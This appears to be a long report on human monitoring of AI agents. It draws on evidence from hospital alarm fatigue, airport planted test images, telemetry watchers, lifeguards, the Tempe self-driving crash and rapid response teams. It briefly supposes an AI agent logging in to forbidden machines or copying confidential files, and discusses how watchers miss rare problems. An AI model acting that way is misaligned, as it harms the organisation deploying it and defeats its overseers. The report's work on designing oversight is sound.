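Catching every real problem would hardly raise the share of alerts that are real, because harmless actions cause nearly all the alerts. Reducing false alarms would raise it far more. But to reach a false-alarm rate of 0.01% without missing more problems, the watcher would need a sensitivity (d′) of 5, and few people could judge ambiguous events that well. It is more realistic to choose triggers that harmless activity almost never sets off.

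The last row shows why a better system is harder to watch. When the developer makes the agent ten times safer, a given alert becomes about ten times less likely to be real. This is a reason not to count on the watcher for much additional safety, but the safer agent is still preferable. Even if the watcher ignored every alert, the safer agent would do only ten harmful things, as many as the watcher missed in the original example.

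The same arithmetic applies when software raises the alerts and a person checks them. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* points out that when hazards are rare, designers who want few misses have to accept many more false alarms, which lead people to ignore the alerts. The paper cites Sorkin and Woods, who showed that a person with an automated alarm may outperform a person alone only if the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

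### Alarm fatigue in intensive care

Alarm fatigue occurs in hospitals when so many alarms sound, most of them false or irrelevant, that staff stop reacting to them. They may silence an alarm without checking the patient, or disable it permanently. In 2010, the press reported the death of a patient at a US medical centre. The patient's monitor had given several low-heart-rate alarms before the cardiac arrest, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

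Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. Most of the roughly 2.6 million alarms were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false. The false share was 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, but 97% for one type of slow rhythm. Toothbrushing could set off a false alarm because the movement disturbs the signal.

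One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms that the nurses examined, but that patient alone does not explain the overall figure. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Many of the true alarms were useless too. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, 168 true alarms were for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous rhythm. Only 12 of these episodes, in six patients, lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening. A nurse who had learned from experience that these alarms rarely needed action would have been right nearly every time, but would have misjudged the episodes that threatened those six patients' lives.

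Drew and colleagues did not measure how nurses responded, so their figures describe the conditions that produce alarm fatigue, not how much harm it did. They also found causes that hospitals and manufacturers could fix. The monitors recorded the heart from seven angles but did not use all of them to detect heartbeats. In more than 90% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one of the seven recordings clearly showed it beating. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, but nobody changed the alarm limit of 130, so the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

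False alarms are much rarer in some hospitals. Pidoux, Conus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Postoperative Continuous Wireless Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring with Traditional Telemetry*, monitored 53 heart-surgery patients in Switzerland with a standard system and a wireless patch at the same time. False alarms made up 11% of the events reported by the standard system and 3% of those reported by the patch. The researchers credit the standard system's low rate to careful electrode placement and strict alarm settings. The study was small, and atrial flutter or fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder, accounted for nearly half of the true events, so prevalence was high. But the results suggest that a false-alarm rate near 90% is not inevitable.

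The San Francisco hospital turned one type of alarm into a silent message. The alarm was false 95% of the time, and guidelines call for no treatment even when it is true. Drew and colleagues expected the change to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month. Similarly, a trigger in a response plan for an AI system should not interrupt the watcher if nobody would act on a true alert.

However, a stricter trigger can use up the time available to respond. If the alarm for ventricular tachycardia had waited ten seconds, it would have sounded for 85% fewer true episodes. A 30-second wait would have silenced the alarm for even more brief episodes, but it would have delayed the alarm for all 12 emergencies, and Drew and colleagues considered so long a wait too extreme.

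### Planted test signals

If people miss problems because they are rare, an organisation can plant fake ones. Many countries require airports to do this with threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports the item, the system immediately reveals that it was a test.

The tests make targets more common and give screeners feedback, which they almost never get from real threats. They also measure each screener's hit rate. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that at many European airports, a screener whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

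In four experiments, Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets help people find the real ones. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. One in ten of the original displays contained a T, and the students got no feedback on the original displays. For about half the students, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and gave feedback after each, which raised the share of displays with a T to 25%. The other students got a single burst of 50 displays with feedback, half of which contained a T. Both methods improved detection on the original displays.

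A later experiment used an eye tracker and two possible targets, T and O. Planted tests raised the hit rate on unplanted targets from 68.0% to 75.6%. People looked sooner at items that resembled the target the researchers planted more often, so they were less likely to overlook that target. They did not look at more items before giving up.

In the last experiment, the planted tests raised detection of the frequently planted target even without feedback telling people which displays were tests. Becker and colleagues conclude that the tests work mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because people miss some planted targets and, without feedback, those targets can't change how common people expect targets to be.

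False alarms increased with Wolfe's bursts, but not in any of these experiments. However, false alarms here were so rare, below about 2%, that the researchers could not calculate whether people had become more sensitive or less strict.

The gain does not carry over to every kind of target. When all the planted tests showed one letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. The planted targets don't have to match the real ones exactly, since Wolfe's bursts improved detection of guns and knives that differed from those in the bursts. But if an organisation tests its watchers only with cases of an AI agent logging in to forbidden machines, they may get no better at noticing when the agent copies confidential files to a machine it is allowed to use.

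Evidence from real airports is thinner. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates at airports with threat image projection than at airports without it. Screeners who worked with it also said it made the work more engaging. But the airports may also differ in other ways, and US performance data are secret, so outsiders cannot easily check how large the benefit is.

Planted images also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 test images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of the images that placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those that placed it in a bag. The screeners knew that every image was a test, so they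 may have noticed flaws that they would overlook at work. If they do notice such flaws at work, they could learn to look for bad editing instead of weapons.

A good score on planted tests is therefore weak evidence of how well someone detects real threats. At the airport in that study, screeners caught 88% of the planted items, while other screeners have missed up to 95% of targets. These figures show how much a hit rate can depend on what people are looking for, but because they come from different settings, they don't show that planted tests are always easier.

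Someone who plants tests for an AI agent's watcher also has to decide how many to use. In the example of one million actions, raising the prevalence of problems to 1% takes about 10,000 planted actions, or 100 for every real problem. At the same hit and false-alarm rates, nearly half of the watcher's alerts would then concern a planted or real problem, so checking alerts would again seem worthwhile. But 10,000 convincing tests take a lot of work to make, and the watcher could come to assume that any problem is a test.

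Measuring the watcher's performance takes far fewer planted problems. If a watcher catches 180 of 200, the true hit rate for problems of that kind probably lies between about 85% and 94%. If the watcher catches 18 of 20, the rate could be from about 70% to 97%, so 20 tests are too few to tell a good watcher from a mediocre one. The organisation also has to count false alarms during ordinary work, because a watcher who reports everything would pass every planted test.

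## What jobs with dedicated watchers show

Parasuraman's volunteers caught a computer's failures much more reliably when watching for them was their only task. If that carries over to real work, workplaces with dedicated watchers should catch more problems than those where people watch alongside other duties. Hospitals allow the most direct comparison, because some wards have a person who only watches heart monitors and others don't, but the benefit there is harder to find than the laboratory result suggests.

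### Monitor watchers on hospital wards

Hospital patients who need heart monitoring but not intensive care usually wear a small transmitter that sends their heart rhythm to a bank of screens, a system called telemetry. *What Happened on Telemetry?* (Sandau and Funk, 2019), a commentary for a US government patient-safety agency, describes several ways of staffing the screens. On some wards, nurses glance at them between other tasks and listen for alarms. Some smaller hospitals give the job to intensive-care nurses, who also have critically ill patients to care for. Other hospitals employ monitor watchers, who may be nurses or technicians and do not care for patients directly.

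Monitor watchers are common in United States hospitals. In a national survey by Funk, Ruppel and colleagues (2017), *Use of Monitor Watchers in Hospitals*, 61% of respondents worked at hospitals that used them. Of those respondents, 62% said the watchers sat outside the patients' ward.

Hoffman's *Are Dedicated Monitor Watchers Necessary?* summarises a 1997 study in which Marjorie Funk and her colleagues tested the use of a dedicated watcher on a 26-bed heart ward in a university hospital. For nine months, a registered nurse watched all 26 monitors, checked each alarm immediately, recorded important changes and alerted the patient's own nurse when necessary. For another nine months, the ward had no watcher, and each nurse was responsible for their own patients. The researchers then counted the deaths, transfers to critical care and five kinds of dangerous heart rhythm in the medical records.

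| | With a watcher (1,185 patients) | Without a watcher (1,198 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained ventricular tachycardia (a dangerous fast rhythm) | 73 | 99 |
| Slow rhythms that needed treatment | 101 | 60 |
| Deaths, transfers and the three other rhythms | No significant difference | No significant difference |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, such as age, the odds of sustained ventricular tachycardia were 36% lower with a watcher, and slow rhythms were 1.6 times as likely.

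Hoffman thinks the watcher probably noticed milder changes in the heartbeat that often come before ventricular tachycardia, so that staff could treat them early. She found too little detail to explain the extra slow rhythms. The watcher may simply have found more of them. The study counted a slow rhythm only if staff treated it, so better detection would raise the count even if the patients were no sicker.

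The results are hard to use as a test of detection because a good watcher could lower one count by preventing problems and raise another by finding them. The study also had no independent list of the problems that everyone missed.

The study was also too small to show much about the worst outcomes. Among its 2,383 patients there were only ten deaths, seven cases in which the heart stopped beating and six of ventricular fibrillation. The difference in ventricular tachycardia was barely statistically significant. With seven independent outcomes and no real effect, at least one would look significant about 30% of the time. The difference in slow rhythms was much too large to attribute to chance in this way, but nobody can interpret that result.

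*Monitor-Watcher Use, Nurses' Knowledge of Electrocardiographic Monitoring, and Arrhythmia Detection* (Funk, Fennie and colleagues, 2021) covered many more wards, with 37 heart units in 17 hospitals, 13 of which had monitor watchers. For five days, the researchers compared the rhythm disturbances stored in 1,189 patients' monitors with those that nurses had written down. The nurses' records were not significantly more accurate in units with watchers (p = 0.94). If watchers made no difference, chance alone would usually produce a gap at least as large as the one found.

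However, this study measured more than the watcher's attention. If a watcher saw a disturbance but the nurse did not write it down, that counted as an error. The result therefore suggests that having a watcher did not make the whole process, from the screen to the patient's record, more accurate. Hospitals also chose which units got watchers, and if they chose the units that most needed help, the comparison would understate the benefit.

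The same researchers checked whether nurses forget how to read a heart trace when a watcher does it for them, a common worry about the role. They gave 1,136 nurses a 20-question test and found no significant link between having a watcher and the nurses' scores.

Watchers might still be useful as a filter. NEJM Journal Watch describes a study at an urban teaching hospital where about 66 patients a day were on telemetry. Each patient produced around five alerts a day, or one every four minutes across the group. The watchers, who were medical assistants with extra training, screened these alerts so that nurses could do other work. Sandau and Funk think this could reduce alarm fatigue. It also shifts the risk of error to the watcher, since a nurse may never hear about an alarm the watcher wrongly dismisses.

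### The Cleveland Clinic's monitoring unit

Technicians at the Cleveland Clinic, a large US hospital group, monitor patients from a separate site. They track heart rhythms along with measures such as blood pressure and oxygen levels, and some have worked as paramedics. The clinic reports that the monitoring unit sent 410,534 notifications about 99,048 patients in its first 13 months, or roughly one every 83 seconds.

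The unit is a second line of defence. Alarms still sound at the nursing station, and the technicians are there to make sure that nobody misses the important ones. Cantillon and colleagues published the unit's results in JAMA in 2016, and Amuthan, Burkle and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility and Usability of Patch-based Continuous Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring*, restate the main figures:

- The unit gave accurate early notice in 79% of cases in which a ward called the hospital's emergency team.
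- When technicians used their discretion to call the emergency team directly before a cardiac arrest, the patient's circulation returned in 93% of cases.
- About 42% of all notifications concerned equipment problems, such as an electrode that had stopped working.

Wards called the emergency team for 3,243 patients, but the 79% covers only the 979 whose heart rate or rhythm had changed in the preceding hour. The unit gave accurate notice for 772 of them, so it missed about one in five of the emergencies it had a reasonable chance of seeing. It could not be expected to catch many of the others from a heart trace.

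The 93% is 25 patients out of 27. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 98%. The figure also counts every patient whose circulation returned, whether or not they survived to go home.

A bigger problem with crediting the technicians for these outcomes is that Cantillon and colleagues did not randomly assign wards to the unit or to ordinary monitoring. The technicians decided when to call the emergency team directly, and they may have done so mostly when the warning was clear and there was time to help. Ward staff could hear their own alarms and might have reacted anyway. The hospital also introduced stricter criteria for putting patients on telemetry, so a change in alarms or cardiac arrests could come from monitoring different patients. The results show that off-site watchers can give useful warnings on a large scale, but not how many lives they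 saved.

Equipment notifications add to the technicians' work, but they are useful because a patient with a loose electrode is unprotected until somebody fixes it. In a small later study, Amuthan and colleagues had 11 patients wear an additional monitoring patch. A heart specialist agreed with the technicians' reading of all 42 events that the unit had detected. But the patch also recorded four disturbances, in two patients, that the unit missed because an electrode had failed. More attentive technicians could not have caught these disturbances, because they never appeared on the screen.

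### Technicians who check alerts from patients at home

Some monitoring services use technicians only after software has flagged a problem. Lin, Kumar and colleagues studied one such service, run by Philips, in *Impact of Emergent Physician Notifications from Mobile Cardiac Outpatient Telemetry* (2026). Patients wear a patch at home for about a month. If its software detects an emergency, the patch sends the recording through a phone to a monitoring centre. A technician checks the recording and, if the emergency looks real, calls the patient's doctor at any hour.

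Over 28 months, 122 of 8,404 patients had an event that the technicians treated as an emergency. Two heart specialists at each hospital reviewed the recordings and agreed with the technician's diagnosis in 102 cases, or about 84%. Some of the 20 disagreements were about which kind of fast rhythm the patient had, and in three the signal turned out to be electrical noise.

The specialists looked only at events that had already led to a call, so this figure is not a hit rate, and the study does not show how many emergencies the software missed or the technicians dismissed. The study also included only the first emergency for each patient.

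The study divides the delay into stages:

| Stage | Median time | Range for the middle half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| From the event to the monitoring centre | 7 minutes | 3.5 to 62.5 minutes |
| From the centre to the doctor | 42 minutes | 18 to 101 minutes |
| From the doctor to the patient | 212.5 minutes | 18 to 899 minutes |

The study's summary gives 42 minutes as the time between the event and the call to the doctor, but its detailed results measure from when the recording reached the centre. If the detailed results are right, the typical wait before the doctor heard about the event was somewhat longer. Either way, the longest delay came after the technician had finished their part.

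Lin and colleagues call the process efficient compared with devices that patients post back for analysis, which can take more than four weeks. A service that takes most of an hour to reach a doctor may be quite good for deciding who needs a pacemaker, and 24 patients received an implanted device afterwards, but it would be far too slow for a cardiac arrest. Three of the researchers work for Philips, which is another reason to want an independent study.

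Technicians who review heart recordings do a different kind of work, but their hit rate has been measured. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* compared technicians with an AI model on recordings from 14,606 patients, who wore monitors for an average of two weeks. The technicians found 80.3% of critical rhythm disturbances, and the model found 98.6%. The technicians completely missed a critical disturbance in about 44 of every 1,000 patients, compared with about three for the model.

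The technicians worked from recordings, so they did not have to stay alert for an event at an unknown moment. The percentages also don't show how many false alarms each produced. But if software can recognise a sign this well, relying on a person to spot it makes little sense.

### Lifeguards

A lifeguard's job is closer to the confined-space attendant's. Lifeguards watch people directly and begin the rescue themselves. The American Red Cross's *Red Cross Lifeguard Surveillance Guidelines* (2023) use a 1984 explanation of why people drown in guarded water. The lifeguard fails to recognise the drowning, has other duties that intrude on watching, or is distracted. Those duties can be as ordinary as sweeping the deck or picking up litter.

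An employer can free lifeguards from chores such as sweeping, but they may still struggle to recognize when someone is drowning. A drowning person usually cannot shout or wave, as people do in films, because their mouth is under water and their arms are pressing down on the surface. In a passive drowning, the person slips under quietly and gives even less warning.

Studies disagree on how much better lifeguards are than other people at recognising a drowning. According to the American Red Cross, two American studies found that lifeguards were often no better. British studies found that they were better, although even experienced lifeguards frequently missed passive drownings. The American studies used whichever lifeguards were easily available, so differences in training may explain some of the disagreement.

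Experience seems to help watchers detect problems. *Towards a "Rescue Ready" Mindset* (Doyle and Webber, 2019) cites a study of beach lifeguards in which experience was the only factor that reliably predicted who would detect a simulated drowning. The American Red Cross reports similar results for experts in other kinds of visual search, including radiologists and air traffic controllers. But real drownings are rare, so a lifeguard on a quiet beach can go years without seeing one. Videos and drills can supply the missing examples. Virtual reality lets trainees practise in fog or large crowds and find out immediately what they missed, though the evidence so far is more about how realistic the simulations are than about how trainees perform in later rescues.

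Under the guidelines, a lifeguard should also search the whole assigned zone, from the bottom of the water to the surface, within 30 seconds. This limits how much of the time budget the watcher uses up. If someone gets into trouble just after the lifeguard has looked past them, the lifeguard should look at them again within about 30 seconds, but may still not recognise the trouble.

Some American training programmes have taught lifeguards to move their eyes in fixed geometric patterns. The American Red Cross found no support for this in the research and thinks it may be harmful, because following the pattern takes attention away from the swimmers. A rule that sets how soon lifeguards must look at everyone again leaves them free to spend longer on a child near deep water.

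The guidelines recommend a break of 10 to 15 minutes every hour. That is more than many jobs allow, but it still leaves watches of 45 to 50 minutes, which is long enough for most of the vigilance decrement to occur.

Doyle and Webber argue that lifeguards who are watching the water should do nothing else. They also note that a lifeguard who concentrates on one area may miss gradual changes around it. In their example from a New Zealand beach with about 1,500 visitors, the team leader dealt with this by giving himself no fixed task and not letting any lifeguard watch alone. While his colleagues concentrated on the swimmers, he noticed that the surf was growing and the currents were getting stronger.

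Four swimmers were then swept towards rocks, and the team lost sight of three. The leader closed the swimming area, called a rescue helicopter and asked the next beach for help before anyone knew whether the swimmers were hurt. He had agreed the backup with the neighbouring team that morning. The lifeguards rescued everyone, including one person they found under water, who recovered fully. The rescue is a good illustration of watching and advance planning together, but a single successful case cannot show how often the arrangement works.

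### The Tempe crash and robotaxi monitors

People assigned to watch an automated system do not always watch it. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Uber employee behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road and the automated system and take over if necessary, but she was streaming a television programme on her phone.

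The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also designed the software to hold back emergency braking for one second, partly because false alarms could make the car brake unnecessarily. The company relied on the operator to act when the software did not, but she looked up only about a second before the impact, too late to avoid it. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

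The operator was not strictly a dedicated watcher, because she also had to check messages on a screen and mark events for engineers. A second employee in the car could have done this work, but Uber had stopped using one some months earlier. That left the operator with more to do and nobody else there to notice her looking at her phone.

The Board named the operator's distraction as the main cause, but it also blamed Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. A camera in the car filmed the operator, yet managers rarely checked such recordings. After the crash, Uber put two people in its test cars again and added a system that monitored the operators' attention in real time. Such a system can catch someone looking at a phone but is less likely to catch someone who faces the road while thinking about something else.

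Robotaxi companies have since divided the job in different ways. When Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in the front passenger seat to monitor the car. Waymo carries passengers with no employee on board. Its remote staff are on-call responders who answer questions the car sends in ambiguous situations. They can help with a blocked road, but only if the car detects that it needs help, and the car in Tempe gave no alert until a fraction of a second before the crash.

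### The shift technical advisor

Another kind of watcher checks the judgment of people who are already paying attention. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators had plenty of alarms, but they mistakenly thought there was too much water in the system and cut back the emergency supply. The leak continued for more than two hours, until a supervisor who had recently arrived suggested closing a backup valve.

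The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded by requiring plants to have a shift technical advisor, someone with engineering training who did not operate the controls. The advisor's job in an emergency was to work out what was happening and advise the shift supervisor. This independence mattered because operators who are busy carrying out a response can easily keep following a mistaken diagnosis. The advisor did not have to watch the panels all day, which avoided some of the boredom of the job. However, an advisor who was elsewhere in the plant had to reach the control room and catch up before they could help.

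In 1985 the Commission allowed plants to combine the advisor's role with that of a senior operator. This gives the control room an engineer who knows the plant well and is already there, but who may be busy handling the emergency. It is hard to judge from the industry's later record how much an independent advisor helps, because some plants did not keep one, and plants also improved their training, instruments and emergency procedures at the same time. The case for a separate advisor rests more on what went wrong at Three Mile Island than on any measured improvement.

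### Workload, feedback and getting help

Together, these jobs give only modest support to the idea that removing other duties improves detection. Other duties can clearly do harm, as when a lifeguard is sweeping the deck. But a watcher with no other duties may still have too much to watch, face signs that are hard to recognise, or be unable to reach anyone.

The best evidence on workload comes from a randomised experiment, *Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (Segall, Hobbs and colleagues, 2015). In it, 42 technicians and nurses each spent four hours watching 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients. The displays used real heart recordings, plus one simulated patient who went into ventricular fibrillation. Participants also had to document events and report them by phone, as in the real job.

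The more patients participants had, the longer they took to report the emergency. Those with 48 patients failed to report it within 20 seconds significantly more often than those with any smaller number. Each participant had only one such emergency and knew they were in a study, so the times may not match those on a real night shift. But the researchers decided how many patients each participant had, which makes the effect of workload easier to isolate than usual.

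Part of the difficulty may be that more patients also mean more notes and phone calls. The role was meant to free watchers from a second job, but their own paperwork can become one. There is no standard limit on the number of patients per watcher, and some hospital watchers have as many as 72. Someone watching AI agents would face the same problem if they had to write up every alert from dozens of agents.

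Feedback from the people who receive the warnings can reduce the watchers' workload. At the Cleveland Clinic, nurses tell the technicians which abnormal readings are usual for a particular patient. One patient had frequent extra heartbeats that did not need treatment, so the staff raised that patient's alarm limit to 20 a minute, and the number of alarms fell considerably.

Watchers can also learn to ignore things that matter. In the 11-patient study, while the patch was picking up too much noise to be useful, ordinary telemetry showed 30 abnormal rhythms that the technicians sent no notification about. Amuthan and colleagues explain that the technicians had learned to ignore these patients' usual abnormalities, but also describe the 30 rhythms as clinically meaningful, so it is unclear whether the technicians were right to stay silent. A hospital that adjusts its alarms in this way needs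 to review some of the events that no longer produce a warning.

Practice seems to matter most when the sign is hard to recognise. Experience helped beach lifeguards spot a drowning, but *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time* (Segall, Joines and colleagues, 2022) found that it made no difference to response times. The researchers staged dangerous heart rhythms on six wards in three hospitals, timing the watchers in 62 simulations and the wards in 128. Perhaps anyone trained to read a heart monitor can recognise such a dangerous rhythm, so further years on the job add little.

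Even a watcher who recognises the problem has to reach somebody. Sandau and Funk describe a 78-year-old woman in hospital with a severe infection. A technician in another part of the building saw her heart slowing and phoned the ward several minutes before anyone there started resuscitation. Her nurse was busy with another patient, so the ward put the technician on hold. He watched the heartbeat slow further and then stop. When he called again, nobody answered, and he wondered whether the staff were already with her or the reading was wrong. By then her nurse had found her without a pulse, and the staff could not revive her.

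In simulations by Segall and colleagues, hospital wards responded faster when an intermediary passed on the warning than when the watcher contacted the nurse directly. They also responded faster when the watcher sat on the ward, and more slowly when nurses felt they had more work. The researchers could not fully separate these effects from other differences between the hospitals. Using an intermediary may be faster because the intermediary is usually free to answer and can see which nurse is available, while a direct call may reach a nurse who is busy.

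A watcher needs a phone line that someone is responsible for answering, and a next step if nobody does. Sandau and Funk recommend a backup contact, such as the hospital's emergency team, for when the patient's nurse cannot be reached. At the Cleveland Clinic, the phone system holds an up-to-date list of which nurse has which patient, and there is a separate crisis phone for emergencies. A policy written for US veterans' hospitals requires nurses to respond immediately to urgent calls from the monitoring staff.

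## Why a detected problem may not be stopped

Even when a watcher raises the alarm and someone answers the phone, the problem may continue. Four things can go wrong after detection:

- People misread the sign, as when a nurse puts a patient's fast breathing down to anxiety.
- People read the sign correctly but nobody decides to act, perhaps because the nurse and the doctor each expect the other to do it.
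- Somebody decides to act, but too late.
- Somebody acts in time, but the action does not work or makes matters worse.

These failures need different remedies. A clearer display can help a nurse who misreads a patient's warning sign, but not one who understands it and is waiting for a doctor's permission. Much of the best evidence comes from hospitals, where records show when a patient first had a warning sign and when somebody called for help.

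### Rapid response systems

Hospitals have teams that rush to patients whose hearts have stopped. A rapid response system sends help earlier, while a patient on an ordinary ward is still getting worse. The first rapid response team started work in Sydney in 1989, according to *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019), a review of 31 studies. Australian hospitals call these teams medical emergency teams.

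The system has two main parts, which doctors call limbs. The afferent limb is the ward staff, who measure the patient's vital signs, recognise that the patient is deteriorating and call for help. The efferent limb is the team that comes, usually with intensive-care skills and often with its own drugs and equipment. The ward staff should call the team if a patient meets any of the written calling criteria. This is a pre-committed response plan, but the people who carry it out have many other duties and are not dedicated watchers.

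Shearer, Marshall and colleagues (2012), in *What stops hospital clinical staff from following protocols?*, studied four hospitals in Melbourne, and Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues (2016), in *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team*, studied one in Portugal. The main calling criteria at these hospitals were similar but not identical:

| | Melbourne | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | Below 6 or above 30 | Below 5 or above 36 |
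| Heartbeats per minute | Above 130 | Below 40 or above 140 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | Below 90 despite treatment | Below 90 |
| Blood oxygen | Below 90% while on oxygen | No limit |
| Consciousness | Reduced | Suddenly disturbed, or down by two points on a coma scale |
| Staff judgment | Concerned about the patient | Concerned about the patient |

A patient with a pulse of 135 therefore qualifies for a call in Melbourne, but in the Portuguese hospital only if something else is wrong or the staff are worried. Al-Qahtani and Al-Dorzi (2010), in *Rapid response systems in acute hospital care*, think worry is a reasonable criterion because staff who rely only on the numbers will miss many patients at risk.

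A hospital's response team should usually have enough time to help. Al-Qahtani and Al-Dorzi report that warning signs come before almost all critical events in hospital, by six to eight hours on average, and that the team should reach the patient within 15 minutes of the call.

### How often the call is late or missing

Boniatti, Azzolini and colleagues followed 1,148 patients in Brazil whom an emergency team had seen over 18 months (*Delayed Medical Emergency Team Calls and Associated Outcomes*, 2013). The failure rate was almost the same as in the Portuguese study, but the two studies defined failure differently. The Brazilian definition in the table comes from Difonzo.

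| Study | What counted as a failure | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Barbosa and colleagues, Portugal | Staff called more than 15 minutes after the patient met a criterion | 63 of 285 calls (22.1%) |
| Boniatti and colleagues, Brazil | The patient had met a criterion between 30 minutes and 24 hours before the team's review | 246 of 1,148 patients (21.4%) |
| Shearer and colleagues, Australia | The patient had met a criterion in the past 24 hours and nobody had called | 10 of 23 patients (43%) |

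The Portuguese and Brazilian studies looked only at cases where someone had called, so they left out every patient for whom nobody did. One morning in April 2009, the Australian researchers went through the charts of 570 adults on ordinary wards, whether or not anyone had called, and found 23 who had met a criterion. Their higher figure is probably closer to what a watcher's employer would want to know, but 23 patients are too few for a precise estimate.

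The Portuguese figure is also uncertain because the paper describes the delay in two different ways. The methods section describes a delay of more than 15 minutes, but the results section describes the same 63 cases as patients who had met the criteria six hours before the call. The difference matters a lot because a patient's condition can change within an hour. The study also excluded 116 calls with incomplete forms.

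Difonzo found nine studies of late or missing calls, with rates from 21.4% to 57%. *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score* describes an analysis with a stricter standard, which found that staff had followed every step of the response plan in only 12 of 144 serious events at a Danish hospital. Many of the failures came before anyone could have called, because staff monitored the patient late in 81% of the cases.

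Some staff misread warning signs. Many hospitals use an early warning score, which staff calculate by adding up points for each abnormal measurement. Difonzo cites a simulation in which only 11% of nurses trained to use such a score calculated it correctly. In another study, staff miscalculated the score for 18.9% of patients, and made mistakes more often when the score was high.

Better monitoring does not necessarily lead to more timely calls for help. In a study by Tirkkonen and colleagues, described by Difonzo, wards with automated monitoring had much more complete records of vital signs than ordinary wards. Yet staff failed to call in time for 81% of patients with automated monitoring, compared with 53% of patients on ordinary wards. The difference may arise simply because frequent measurements reveal more occasions when staff should have called. Even so, staff did not act on all the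 warnings they had.

### Why people who see a problem do not act

Shearer and colleagues also spent several weeks looking for patients who had a cardiac arrest, died or went to intensive care unexpectedly after meeting the criteria for at least four hours. They found 31 cases with a missed call and interviewed 91 staff involved. Of these, 63 (69%) had recognised that the patient met the criteria but did not call, and 69 (76%) had been quite or very worried about the patient.

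They usually did something else. About half waited for a doctor to review the patient, and about half were giving a treatment or waiting for a test. Their most common reasons for not calling the team, out of 83 usable interviews, were:

- the situation seemed to be under control on the ward (45 people),
- the intensive-care team was already involved but had no free bed (25),
- the staff present had experience with this kind of patient (14), and
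- the doctors had communicated or set priorities poorly (13).

The staff followed a different rule from the written one, which required a call for a pulse above 130. On a heart ward, the local rule was closer to "call if this is something we can't handle", and heart specialists feel able to handle a fast pulse. More than 60% of the people interviewed did not know that their patient's case counted as a missed call.

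Experience with the criteria probably encouraged staff not to call. Of the 23 patients in the one-day survey, only one came to serious harm, and the other 22 were fine whether or not anyone had called. As with the hospital alarms that are nearly always false, staff who ignore such a trigger will usually see no harm result. But the patient who was harmed needed emergency surgery and a long stay in intensive care, and the researchers thought an earlier call might have prevented this. The researchers themselves finally called the team for a patient who needed surgery that day.

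Having experts nearby may also make people less likely to call. The two smaller hospitals, which had no intensive-care unit, accounted for only one of the 31 missed calls. At the larger hospitals, staff who had already spoken to intensive care were often unsure who was now responsible for the patient. But the smaller hospitals also had fewer very sick patients, so the study can't show that this uncertainty caused the difference.

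Shearer and colleagues conclude that most of the problem is social, and they question the value of colour-coded charts and mandatory calling rules. This conclusion goes a little far, since almost a third of the staff they interviewed had not recognised that the patient met the criteria. The interviews also took place after something had gone badly wrong, so staff may have remembered being more worried than they were. They may also have given the most respectable reason for not calling, and only one admitted to feeling too junior.

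Fear and rank appear more prominently in *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* (O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues, 2021), which combined 18 interview and observation studies with 599 participants. Some nurses expected the team to criticize them for wasting its time, often because it had done so before. Others had angered the patient's own doctor, who thought they should have come to him first. Team members sometimes felt that nurses stopped taking responsibility for the patient after calling them.

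Junior staff, who could report problems only to senior colleagues, also described telling one about a patient, seeing nothing happen and then getting the blame when the patient collapsed.

Both overconfidence and self-doubt could cause trouble. Some staff trusted their own judgment more than the score, while others waited until they were sure. Patients with long-term lung disease usually have readings outside the normal range, but hospitals rarely adjusted the limits for them, so staff learned to ignore the warnings.

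These studies explain what holds people back but not how often each reason applies. Surveys suggest that people hold back much more often because they follow the usual chain of command than because they are afraid. In one survey of Canadian nurses that Difonzo cites, 75.9% would contact the responsible doctor before the emergency team, while 15.4% mentioned fear of criticism. But following the chain of command is not always faster or safer. In the Brazilian hospital, 29% of doctors' calls were late, compared with 18% of nurses'.

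### Late calls and deaths

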